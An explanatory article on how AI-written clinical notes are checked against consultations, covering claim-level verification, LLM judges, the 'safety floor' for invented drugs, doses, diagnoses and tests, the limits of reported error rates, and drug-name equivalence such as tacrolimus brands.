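# Safety floors for AI-written medical notes: which invented drugs, doses, diagnoses and procedures always count as errors

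## How AI-written notes are checked against what was said

An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from a recording or transcript of a medical consultation. A useful draft includes many statements that nobody said aloud, because writing up a consultation means drawing conclusions from it. An evaluator who counted every unspoken statement as a mistake would reject much sound work. A safety floor is a list of statements that still count as errors when the evaluator allows reasonable inference, such as a drug dose with no source or a test that nobody mentioned.

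### From the consultation to the signed note

*For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), divides the process into five steps. A microphone captures the conversation. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then drafts the note, in some products with extra context from the patient's electronic record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text goes into the record. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the same recording can also be used to produce referral letters, letters to the patient and clinical codes, among other things. Under the guidance, a product that only transcribes is probably not a medical device,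 but one that uses generative AI to summarise probably is.

Many notes follow the SOAP format, which grew out of a record-keeping system that the physician Lawrence Weed developed in the 1960s. The letters stand for its four parts. Subjective holds what the patient reports, such as a burning pain and when it began. Objective holds findings such as blood pressure, tenderness when the doctor presses on the stomach, and laboratory results. Assessment gives the diagnoses, and Plan lists the next steps, from prescriptions to follow-up visits. The parts differ in how much they can depart from what was said. A Subjective entry should trace back to something the patient reported, and an Objective entry requires that somebody examined or measured something. The Assessment is the clinician's interpretation, which clinicians often don't say aloud.

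A person checks or signs the AI-written note. In England, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user of the scribe responsible and accountable for accuracy, and requires them to check every note and correct any mistakes before the text enters the record. In the United States, Medicare requires a physician or other qualified practitioner to sign records that AI software has transcribed, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. UTHealth Houston's compliance page for clinicians, *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, provides wording for the signer to declare that they have "reviewed and verified that this documentation accurately reflects the encounter".

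How closely clinicians read a draft before signing it is harder to establish. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had made no changes to 14.9% of them. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes, and the editing data can't distinguish them from drafts that nobody read. Checking a note against the conversation later is not always possible, because NHS England allows organisations to delete both the recording and the transcript after sign-off unless they need them to monitor the tool.

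### Splitting the note into claims

While the transcript exists, evaluators can compare the note with it piece by piece. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), by a research team at the scribe vendor Augnito, sets out the method formally. The team extracts a set of facts, *F* = {*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ}, from the transcript *T* (symptoms, medications, durations and the physician's observations). From the note *S*, they extract a set of claims, *C* = {*c*₁, …, *c*ₘ}, where a claim is one checkable statement. For each claim, they look for a basis anywhere in *F* and give a verdict.

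Whether a note is checked sentence by sentence or claim by claim affects the result. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks hospital summaries against patient records. In one of their examples, a summary attributes a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes the patient was intubated for procedures. The sentence as a whole is partly right, and splitting it into claims shows that the intubation is supported but the reason given for it is not. Chung and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their texts as simple claims of this kind, which produced 9,108 claims from material containing 4,182 sentences. Rewriting also made doctors' summaries easier to check, since 19.8% of their sentences were fragments, instructions, questions or otherwise impossible to judge true or false, compared with 0.4% of the rewritten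 claims.

A claim also has to specify the person it concerns. Physicians in the Davis pilot reported a note that listed an anxiety medication for the patient when the spouse was taking it. An evaluator who checked only the drug's name would find it in the conversation and miss the error.

Checking notes by hand is slow. Chung and colleagues needed 25 clinicians and 1,618 hours to label 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labeling each one. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to compare a note with its source and flag errors. Its results depend on how its instructions define an error and what evidence it is given.

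### What the evaluator accepts as evidence

The evidence a note is checked against, here called the source facts, may be the transcript alone or the transcript plus the patient's record. This choice can change whether a claim counts as supported. Suppose a patient mentions still being on "my blood pressure tablet", and the draft note has "lisinopril 10 mg daily". The transcript alone supports neither the drug nor the dose. If the source facts also include a record that lists lisinopril 10 mg, both are supported. If the record lists 20 mg instead, the dose in the note conflicts with a source fact.

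Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran into this problem when they audited three commercial scribes, none of which had access to a patient record. Where a patient's name was inaudible on the recording, the products tended to supply one, and one note gave the patient's name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the record would have had the real name. The products also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date, which a scribe in ordinary use could legitimately work out from the date of the visit. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with at least one verified failure fell from 31.3% to 24.8%. About a fifth of the failing notes therefore had no other verified failure.

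Checking against more evidence still leaves gaps. In the data that Chung and colleagues used, the doctors who wrote the original summaries had also talked with patients at the bedside and read notes from other units, but the stored records included neither. A true statement from one of those talks would therefore have no support in the file. AI scribes have a similar gap because they capture only sound. *Beyond human ears* points out that they miss body language and visible distress. A verdict of "unsupported" therefore means that the evaluator found no evidence for a claim, not that the claim is false.

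The transcript can also be wrong. O'Kane and colleagues cite a test of speech recognition on orthodontic dictation in which one system transcribed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as an instruction to wear it for at least ten minutes. A note that repeated the ten minutes would match its transcript, and only someone with the original audio or some knowledge of orthodontics would notice the error.

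### Fabrication, contradiction and omission

A fabrication is a claim with no basis in the source facts. Fox and colleagues examined a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a clinician reading the note later might withhold it without good reason.

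A contradiction is a claim that conflicts with a source fact. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from another scribe vendor, gives the example of a note with "patient denies chest pain" after a visit in which the patient mentioned chest pain.

An omission is a fact established in the consultation that the note leaves out. Fox and colleagues found a case in which the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note included a prescription and left out the allergy status.

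An evaluator can check for the first two kinds of error by starting from a claim in the note and searching the source for its basis, but an omission leaves no claim to start from. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the audit by Fox and colleagues, recommends listing the facts that the transcript establishes, then looking for each one in the note. A safety floor covers only what a note asserts, so a note with no invented drug, dose or diagnosis could meet it and still omit an allergy that the next prescriber needed to know about.

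Much of the literature uses the word "hallucination", but inconsistently. Vachhani and colleagues apply it to both fabrications and contradictions. Taylor and colleagues reserve it for inaccurate content that nobody discussed, and use "accidental inclusion" for real remarks that the software misattributed or should have left out. UTHealth Houston gives the example of a parent who mentions being exhausted with the kids lately, and whose note then reads "patient reports fatigue and increased stress at home". It classes this as a hallucination, although the parent did mention exhaustion and the software wrongly inferred a symptom from small talk.

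### Why a note cannot be a transcript

A literal standard would stop bad inferences by forbidding inference altogether, counting any claim as an error unless somebody explicitly stated it in the source facts. The rule is simple to apply, but clinicians do not write notes this way. O'Kane and colleagues observe that transcription requires fidelity to the spoken words, whereas making a record from them requires judgment about what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out. Vachhani and colleagues go further and describe documentation as interpretation.

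Some of that interpretation only translates the patient's words into medical terms. If a patient describes "pain after I eat" and the note records "postprandial pain", the note adds nothing to what the patient reported, even though nobody said "postprandial". The same is true when a patient mentions Zestril and the note lists lisinopril, its generic name. An evaluator can settle most of these cases with a medical dictionary and a list of drug names.

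In a harder case from Abridge's white paper, a doctor and patient discuss continuing the patient's metformin and monitoring HbA1c, and the note refers to "diabetes", a word neither of them used. Metformin lowers blood sugar, and HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. "Diabetes" isn't a synonym for either, so the note has added a diagnosis. Most readers would want it there, since a plan to continue metformin makes little sense without the condition it treats.

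Abridge classes this as a reasonable inference, meaning that other readings are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently reach the same conclusion from the transcript alone. If other readings are also plausible and most clinicians would hesitate, Abridge calls the inference questionable. The metformin case passes mostly because the two clues support each other. Each has other explanations on its own, since doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome and order HbA1c tests to screen people who have no diagnosis. Even together, the clues could fit a patient with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but below the diabetic range. Abridge concedes that clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable.

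An evaluator who accepts the word "diabetes" here is using an inference-aware standard, which allows paraphrases, synonyms and the conclusions that a trained clinician would draw. Such an evaluator cannot work from a list of acceptable words, because the terms that are harmless in Abridge's example can be harmful errors when the facts are different. In the Davis pilot, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They gave a 4 to a false statement that the patient had diabetes and a 5 to a false statement that the patient was continuing the current dose of metformin.

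Suppose the draft in Abridge's example also said "continue metformin 500 mg twice daily", although nobody gave a dose during the visit and no record supplied one. A clinician skimming the note would find nothing odd, because 500 mg is an ordinary dose, and an evaluator who has just accepted "diabetes" because it fits the picture may accept 500 mg for the same reason. But the conversation that points to diabetes does not point to 500 mg over 1,000 mg, since patients on either dose could have had the same exchange with their doctor. Vachhani and colleagues, who argue for the lenient standard, therefore keep a fixed set of claims that fail under it, including a dose with no source. An evaluator using this standard can accept "postprandial" and "diabetes" but must reject the 500 mg, even if it is a likely guess.

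## How a lenient evaluation works and where the floor stops it

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani and colleagues compared two LLM judges on the same notes, one applying a literal standard and the other an inference-aware standard with a safety floor. They used a language model to write a SOAP note from each of 100 anonymized transcripts in specialties including cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology and family medicine. Human annotators also reviewed the notes, so the team could compare each judge's error rate with a human one.

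### Five tiers of claim

Both judges mark each claim in a note as supported or hallucinated. To separate inference from invention, Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into five tiers, one of which has two parts.

| Tier | Source | Note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | Patient reports a headache | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
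| 2b. Equivalent drug name | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning pain in the upper abdomen, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | Patient states no family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies alcohol | An alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

Most of the argument concerns the boundary between Tier 3 and Tier 4. A Tier 3 claim follows from the symptoms by ordinary clinical reasoning, and a Tier 4 claim has no basis in the transcript. Vachhani and colleagues warn that if an evaluator counts both as errors, developers who tune a scribe against the score may train it to leave out reasoning the note needs. The inflated score would also mislead anyone deciding whether the model is fit for clinical use.

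The Tier 4 example doesn't help much in finding the boundary between Tiers 4 and 5. The note records a family history of diabetes, but the patient said there was none, so the entry contradicts the transcript and belongs in Tier 5. The same entry would be a clearer Tier 4 example if nobody had discussed relatives during the consultation. The error rate is the same in both cases, because both tiers get the same verdict. But the inventions that are hardest to catch don't contradict anything in the transcript, and the table has no example of one.

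### From the literal judge to the inference-aware judge

The literal judge is prompted to mark anything "not directly stated" as hallucinated, so it flagged "dyspnea on exertion" when the patient had described getting breathless on the stairs.

Vachhani and colleagues gave the inference-aware judge a new prompt that lists what the judge must accept. A paraphrase or a more technical term passes, so "throat irritation" can become "pharyngeal sensitivity". A medically reasonable inference also passes, including a diagnosis the physician never named. The judge also accepts treatment goals that fit the physician's decisions, and stock summaries such as "hemodynamically stable" if the vital signs were normal.

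For each claim, the system also searches a knowledge base and adds the relevant entries to what this judge reads. The knowledge base draws on SNOMED CT, a standardized vocabulary of clinical terms and the relations between them; ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases; and open drug resources that pair brand names with generic ones. An entry might confirm that two names refer to one drug, that a group of symptoms fits a recognized diagnosis, or that a plan follows a guideline. Matching a generic name to a brand name shows that the note records a drug the patient mentioned. But if a plan follows a guideline, that shows only that it would have been sensible, and the doctor may not have made it.

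Two further rules apply to every claim. The synonym rule, which the team labels "non negotiable", requires the judge to always treat brand and generic names as equivalent. The cross-section rule requires it to look for support among the facts from all four parts of the SOAP note. The literal judge had no cross-section rule, so it could flag a Plan entry that mentioned a penicillin allergy even though the allergy was among the Subjective facts. Adding this rule has little to do with leniency, because a careful reviewer applying a literal standard would also have looked through the whole conversation. Some of the literal judge's excess flags therefore came from a defect in its design.

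The inference-aware judge then takes each claim through five steps, with hallucination as the "verdict of last resort":

1. State the claim.
2. Search all four sections of facts for a direct mention, a synonym, a translation or a paraphrase.
3. If there is one, mark the claim as supported and stop.
4. If there is none, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a terminology upgrade. If it is, mark it as supported and stop.
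5. Otherwise, mark it as hallucinated and give the specific reason.

### The four conditions of the floor

After setting out what the judge should accept, Vachhani and colleagues add what they call a "hard safety floor". The judge must mark a claim as hallucinated if it states any of the following:

- "a specific medication, dose, frequency, or duration with no equivalent in the facts", so lisinopril can stand for Zestril, but 500 mg cannot stand for a dose that nobody gave;
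- "a diagnosis neither stated nor inferable from the symptom picture", which leaves room for a diagnosis that the doctor never named if the symptoms point to it;
- "a procedure or test not mentioned", with no exception for one that the doctor would have been wise to order;
- "any detail that directly contradicts a stated fact", whatever the subject.

Under this wording, a clinician's inference can support a diagnosis, but a drug, dose or test must be mentioned in the source facts or have an equivalent there.

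These conditions only roughly match Tiers 4 and 5, though Vachhani and colleagues equate the two and call them the "true patient safety boundary". One of their Tier 4 examples is an invented family history of colorectal cancer, which is not a drug, a test or a diagnosis of the patient. The judge should still reject it at the last of the five steps, because nothing in the transcript supports it, but the floor does not clearly require that verdict the way it does for an invented dose.

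### Three error rates and what they can prove

The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the literal judge, 9.1% with the inference-aware judge and 10.4% with the human annotators. Vachhani and colleagues describe the literal rate as nearly three times the human one, though it is closer to 3.4 times. They conclude that the evaluation design caused the literal judge's extra flags and that the inference-aware judge nearly matched human judgment.

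The case against the literal standard is fairly strong. The literal judge's flag rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than the annotators', so if both rates are shares of the same claims, they disagreed on at least 24.8% of them. Few clinicians would defend the published examples of the judge's flags, such as "postprandial" for pain after eating.

The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% is much weaker evidence, because two reviewers can flag almost the same number of claims without flagging the same ones. For example, if the annotators flag 10 claims out of 100 and the judge flags 9, any of the following cases is possible.

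| Flagged by both | Annotators only | Judge only | Same verdict | Share of annotators' errors that the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 99 of 100 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 91 of 100 | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 81 of 100 | 0% |

In the last case, the judge misses every error the annotators found and flags nine sound claims, yet its error rate is within one point of theirs. The judge and the annotators still agree on 81% of claims, because most claims are sound and both pass them. Vachhani and colleagues don't report a claim-by-claim comparison between the judge and the annotators, so their averages are consistent with every row.

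Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, make the same point with whole notes. In one constructed example, clinicians consider 5 notes out of 100 unsafe. A judge misses all five and raises five false alarms, so it flags as many notes as the clinicians do and agrees with them on 90 of the 100. The researchers recommend that anyone reporting on a judge publish the two-by-two table of verdicts and the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it detects. They also cite an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system in which LLM judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the same judges had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe.

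A judge and a clinician can also flag the same item for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. When judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. Deciding what is missing is more open-ended than spotting an invented dose, so the mismatch in scribe notes may be smaller, but it could still matter. A judge might flag "metformin 500 mg twice daily" because it failed to find metformin in the transcript, while the annotator objected to the dose. If the transcript did mention metformin, the same judge might not flag the dose.

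The human figure is hard to interpret. Vachhani and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.3 points to normal variation between annotators, but they don't report how many annotators there were, what instructions they followed or how often they agreed. They thank one doctor in the acknowledgments for manually verifying the notes. Clinicians can disagree often on this kind of task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study by another vendor in which ten outside clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine. Their agreement coefficient was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance. Readers can conclude little from a similar total when clinicians disagree that much over individual flags.

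Vachhani and colleagues also report only the combined effect of their changes between the two judges, so there is no way to tell which ones lowered the rate. They rewrote the prompt, added the knowledge base, widened the search to all four sections and imposed the five steps. Fox and colleagues, whose own audit found that the reviewer's instructions alone can change error counts substantially, attribute the nearly fourfold fall to relabeling reasonable inferences as supported. They consider neither standard the correct one and hold that an error rate means little without the method that produced it.

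That objection is weaker for the floor. An invented dose is an error under both the literal and inference-aware standards, so a separate count of floor breaches should depend less on which standard the evaluator prefers. Vachhani and colleagues come close to providing such a count. They report that the claims the inference-aware judge still flagged were mainly fabricated medical history and unsupported medication entries, but they give no numbers for either group.

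### Where the procedure can stop too early

The five steps and the floor can lead to opposite verdicts on the same claim, and Vachhani and colleagues do not state which takes precedence. In the earlier example, "continue metformin 500 mg twice daily", nobody gave the dose. If the judge treats the whole phrase as one claim, it may find metformin among the facts at step 2 and stop at step 3 without checking the dose.

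If the dose is a separate claim, the judge finds no mention of it and goes on to step 4, which checks whether 500 mg twice daily is a reasonable inference. The judge may well accept it, since that is a common starting dose and the knowledge base may confirm this. It then marks the dose as supported and stops. Under the floor the same claim must fail, but none of the five steps checks claims against the floor.

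A judge can miss a contradiction in a similar way. Suppose a patient mentions taking two tablets a day and later corrects this to one. A judge looking for support for "two tablets daily" will find the earlier remark and stop at step 3, because one matching fact anywhere is enough. It would have to keep reading to notice the conflict.

It is unclear whether the floor limits what counts as a reasonable inference at step 4. If it does, a dose without a source never qualifies, and the conflict disappears. The word "must" in the floor suggests that Vachhani and colleagues intended something like this, but they also accept some clinically plausible items that were never mentioned. They say the literal judge was wrong to flag an HbA1c order for a patient with classic diabetes symptoms, because the symptoms made the test sensible. Yet a literal judge flags orders that it cannot find in the conversation,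 and the floor forbids "a procedure or test not mentioned". They also accept an entry about considering a specialist referral that the physician never mentioned, because it matches the standard of care.

The published excerpt from the inference-aware prompt has the same gap. It counts a claim as hallucinated only if it contradicts the transcript, or if it has no basis there and "cannot be reasonably inferred". A judge following only the excerpt could accept any invented dose that is ordinary. The full prompt may well include the floor, but the excerpt does not show how the judge should apply it.

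An evaluator could remove the ambiguity by checking the floor first:

1. Split the claim until each drug, dose, frequency, duration, diagnosis, procedure and test stands on its own.
2. Read every source fact that bears on the claim, including later corrections. If the claim contradicts what was finally established, mark it as an error and stop.
3. If the claim is a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration, look for the same content or an equivalent. If there is none, mark it as an error and stop.
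4. If the claim is a procedure or test, look for a mention of it. If there is none, mark it as an error and stop.
5. If the claim is a diagnosis, ask whether somebody stated it or the symptom picture supports it. If neither is true, mark it as an error and stop.
6. Take the claims that remain through the original five steps.

In this version, the judge could use the knowledge base at step 3 only to match names and units, and could not treat a typical dose listed there as evidence of what this patient takes.

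Heidi Health, another scribe vendor, also checks safety first when it evaluates new versions of its product. A release must pass a safety gate before staff assess the quality of its notes, and some of the company's automated judges look only for particular failures, such as fabricated medications. The gate applies to a whole release and the floor applies to each claim, but failing either one ends the evaluation.

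Putting the prohibitions at the top of a prompt is not enough. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* includes a lenient judge prompt that lists what to flag before what to accept. In one of its worked examples, a patient is doing well on "the new medication", while the note names amitriptyline 50 mg nightly. The example correctly flags the note, but the prompt's definition of fabricated content, which covers drugs and doses, still exempts anything a reader could reasonably infer from context. A floor-first prompt also needs to state explicitly that the judge must not infer a dose from context.

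If the judge checked the floor first, it would flag the HbA1c order and perhaps the referral, which Vachhani and colleagues regard as good documentation, and its error rate would probably rise above 9.1%. The paper does not report how the annotators treated such entries, so it is unclear whether this change would bring the judge closer to their verdicts or further from them.

### Reasonable and questionable inference

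The trouble at step 4 comes partly from the question itself. A judge asked whether a claim is reasonable may answer yes to any claim that fits the picture. Abridge asks instead whether any other reading is plausible, and that more demanding question divides the middle of a scale of support with five levels:

- directly supported, where the content matches the transcript with no meaningful deviation or assumption;
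- circumstantially supported by a reasonable inference, such as "diabetes" in the metformin example;
- circumstantially supported by a questionable inference;
- unmentioned, where the transcript neither covers the claim nor gives grounds to infer it;
- contradiction.

Abridge's scale resembles the tiers of Vachhani and colleagues at both ends, but in the middle it has two levels where they have a single tier for inference. Their example of an acceptable inference is a peptic ulcer, based on burning pain in the upper abdomen that antacids relieve. Those symptoms also fit acid reflux or an inflamed stomach lining, so an evaluator using Abridge's definitions would probably call the ulcer a questionable inference, even with the word "likely" in front of it.

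Heidi Health gives an example of the same middle ground, in which a patient reports chest tightness when walking upstairs. It treats "exertional angina" as a diagnosis the conversation did not support. A more cautious note might call the tightness "suggestive of cardiac aetiology". That wording could be useful to a reader who applies judgment, or risky if later clinicians take it as settled.

Abridge's question also covers the metformin dose. Other doses are equally plausible, so the inference is questionable at best, and an evaluator can reach that verdict without a special rule for doses. But the evaluator has to think of the alternatives and estimate what most clinicians would conclude, and for some doses that estimate could support the note. If an American doctor mentions "low-dose aspirin" and the note lists 81 mg, most colleagues would make the same inference, since that is the usual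 tablet in the US. A British doctor using the same words would normally mean 75 mg. Under the floor, the evaluator has to decide whether 81 mg is equivalent to what the doctor said, which is a narrower question than whether it is a good guess.

Abridge does not set a pass mark on its scale, and it rates the severity of unsupported claims separately. An evaluator who adopted its levels would still have to decide whether a questionable inference counts as an error. The evaluator could combine the two approaches by using the floor to check drugs, doses and tests for a source, then asking Abridge's question instead of the vaguer one at step 4 for the remaining diagnoses and summaries.

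### Planting errors to test the floor

Vachhani and colleagues argue that their lenient judge is no less strict about real fabrications, because both judges rejected the Tier 4 and Tier 5 claims. The only evidence they give is two claims, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither appears in the sample note published with the paper, and neither is a prescribed drug, a dose or a test. They do not report adding known floor breaches to notes and counting how many the judge caught.

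Augnito's products include Omni, a suite that uses ambient and generative AI, according to an interview in India Med Today. A more lenient definition of error lowers the measured error rate of such products, so Augnito has a commercial interest in how error is defined. The definition may still be right, and the examples of over-flagging are convincing regardless of who collected them, but Augnito's interest makes a direct test of the floor more important.

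Other researchers have run tests of this type. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied AI agents that place orders in electronic health records. Ghafouri took records of correctly completed tasks and made 416 faulty copies with one known error each, such as a dose ten times too high or too low. Six LLM judges then reviewed the correct and faulty versions separately. Ghafouri scored each judge by the difference between two rates:

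Δ = P(flag | faulty version) − P(flag | correct version)

A judge that flags everything catches every error but scores zero, because it flags the correct versions just as often. Something close to this happened when the judges saw only the agent's final answer. They flagged 56% of the correct versions and scored −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged. They did far better with the full record of the agent's steps.

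MedGemma, a model tuned on medical material, performed worse than the general-purpose model it was compared with and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Only nine of the planted errors were dose errors in the most serious class, so this is weak evidence about medical models in general, but it does count against assuming that a judge with more clinical knowledge will be stricter about doses. Combining the LLM judges with a rule-based checker with access to the full health record gave the best results, catching 97% of the planted errors.

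Abridge tested its own detector on notes, using an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters. The benchmark includes claims that the company altered so that the transcript no longer fully supported them. Abridge reports that its system caught 97% of the unsupported claims, compared with 82% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. The white paper gives no false alarm rate, so the 97% cannot be converted into a score like Ghafouri's. It also does not separate invented doses from other unsupported claims.

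A test of Augnito's judge would need errors that look ordinary. Even a lenient judge may flag a dose ten times too high. But a judge that checks only whether a claim is reasonable may accept an invented dose that is usual for a drug the patient takes, or a guideline-recommended test that nobody ordered. An evaluator could add one such error to each of the 100 notes, run the judge on both versions, and report the results separately for drugs, doses, diagnoses and tests.

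## Drugs, doses, frequencies and durations

Under the safety floor, a note can include a diagnosis that the symptoms point to, but a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration must be in the source facts, though the wording can differ. An evaluator therefore has to decide which wordings mean the same thing, and for some drugs even a brand name and its generic name don't count as equivalent.

### Why a dose needs a source

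In the sample consultation published with *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a patient has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months. The doctor decides to start a proton pump inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces stomach acid. The timing of the pain and the ibuprofen use help identify the cause, but they are much less help in working out the exact prescription. Omeprazole, lansoprazole and pantoprazole are all proton pump inhibitors, each comes in more than one strength, and many doctors would accept any of them. The generated note says "Initiate proton pump inhibitor" and names no drug. Adding "omeprazole 20 mg once daily" would have been an invention, even though the treatment is sensible.

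A diagnosis is also easier to check later than a dose. A reader who doubts "peptic ulcer disease" can compare it with the symptoms in the same note. Those symptoms can't show whether the doctor chose "omeprazole 20 mg", so a reader who doubts the dose needs other evidence.

When a note leaves the drug unnamed, the doctor has to add it before anyone can rely on the plan. But the doctor can see that something is missing, which would be hard to notice if the note gave a plausible invented dose instead.

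An evaluator can still use clinical knowledge to question an odd drug or dose, even when it appears in the transcript. ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* describes a pharmacist who received an order for procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, for a patient with no recorded history of cancer. The pharmacist called the prescriber, who had meant to order prochlorperazine, a nausea drug, but ended up with the wrong drug while using speech recognition software.

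### Equivalent and invented details

The parts of a medication entry can go wrong separately, so each needs its own check.

| Field | In the source | Equivalent | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Zestril | Lisinopril | Ramipril |
| Dose | Two 500 mg tablets | 1 g | 1 g, maximum 4 g a day |
| Form | A tablet | Oral tablet | Slow-release tablet |
| Frequency | Morning and night | Twice a day | Twice a day with food |
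| Length of treatment | A short course | Short course | Five days |
| Allergy | Penicillin caused a rash | Penicillin allergy (rash) | Penicillin allergy (anaphylaxis) |

A restatement is equivalent to the source if it relies only on the source facts and fixed definitions, such as 1,000 mg to the gram. If it also relies on an assumption about what doctors usually prescribe, it is a guess. Some of the inventions in the table are good advice, such as the 4 g limit, which is the normal daily maximum for an adult taking paracetamol, but including them in the note implies that the doctor gave that advice.

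The floor mentions medication, dose, frequency and duration, but not the drug's form. An evaluator can treat form as part of the "specific medication", because a slow-release tablet and an ordinary one can contain the same drug but need different schedules.

### Wrong names and wrong drugs

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI models read handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, defines equivalent drug names in detail. For each drug, the reference answer lists the accepted names, which can include other spellings and abbreviations, salts or esters that deliver the same active ingredient, and broader terms that include it. A separately marketed drug in the same class does not count, so ramipril would not be accepted for lisinopril, although doctors prescribe both for high blood pressure.

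The accepted names are part of the reference answer, so anyone who doubts a verdict can look them up. An LLM judge that decides whether two names match provides no such list. Somil and colleagues also count an entry as a fabrication if the model fills in a field that the prescription leaves blank. The exception is the active ingredient, which a model usually has to work out from the brand name. For that field, they penalize only a wrong answer.

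AI scribes sometimes record drugs that have no equivalent in the conversation. Fox and colleagues ran the same consultations through three commercial products. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another changed the moisturizer Cetraben to cetirizine, an antihistamine. A judge that checks only whether an entry is reasonable might accept cetirizine, because people take antihistamines for itchy skin, but one that checks for an equivalent in the conversation should reject it, because only the names are similar.

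Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected a case in which an AI scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 scribes the province evaluated recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

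Clinicians also report medication errors in everyday use. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyzed doctors' comments on individual AI-written notes at a large US hospital system. After removing comments unrelated to safety, they classified 72 of the remaining 390 (18.5%) as medication errors, including misspelled names and incorrect doses. That percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often notes contain errors. The data covered 50,123 encounters, but only 55 of the 470 physicians left written comments, and one of them left 151. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it.

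A drug entry can be wrong even when the transcript mentions the drug. Fox and colleagues describe a consultation in which the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as issued prescriptions. A judge that checks only names would pass both entries, because both drugs appear in the source facts. Researcher Maxim Topaz described a related error to Medical Economics (2025), in which a patient reports stopping a drug and the scribe documents it as a new prescription. The judge therefore needs to check the whole claim, such as "started amoxicillin" or "stopped amoxicillin", and not just the drug's name.

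### When the brand name matters

The synonym rule in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, which always treats brand and generic names as equivalent, is a good default. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service generally prefers generic prescribing, partly because a drug has one generic name but may have many brand names, and using the generic name can reduce errors when patients move between care settings. But it also lists situations in which prescribers should use the brand name.

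Tacrolimus, which transplant patients take to prevent organ rejection, is one of the clearest exceptions. Even small differences in its blood level can trigger rejection. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, tells prescribers and pharmacists to use brand names only (*Oral tacrolimus products*, 2012). It had received reports of patients switching between products unintentionally, and a few of these switches had led to toxicity or rejection. Prograf and Advagraf capsules both contain tacrolimus, but patients take Prograf twice a day and Advagraf, which is prolonged-release, once a day. If a prescription does not clearly state the brand, the pharmacist should check with the prescriber.

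The synonym rule is risky here because equivalence normally carries over from one pair to the next:

Prograf = tacrolimus and tacrolimus = Advagraf, so Prograf = Advagraf.

The first two statements are true of the active ingredient, but the conclusion does not hold for the product. The rule as written only matches a brand with a generic name, so it does not directly permit a swap between brands. But a judge with a knowledge base that links both brands to tacrolimus could easily match them with each other.

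The evidence on antiepileptic drugs is less certain. The MHRA's *Antiepileptic drugs* divides them into three categories. Patients taking carbamazepine, phenobarbital, phenytoin or primidone should stay on a specific manufacturer's product. Prescribers should use clinical judgment for a middle category, which includes lamotrigine and valproate. For levetiracetam, gabapentin and six others, they can assume that branded and generic versions have the same effect. The UK's Commission on Human Medicines concluded that chance could explain the reports of patients losing seizure control around the time of a switch, but it could not rule out an effect in every case. The strict advice for some of these drugs is therefore partly a precaution.

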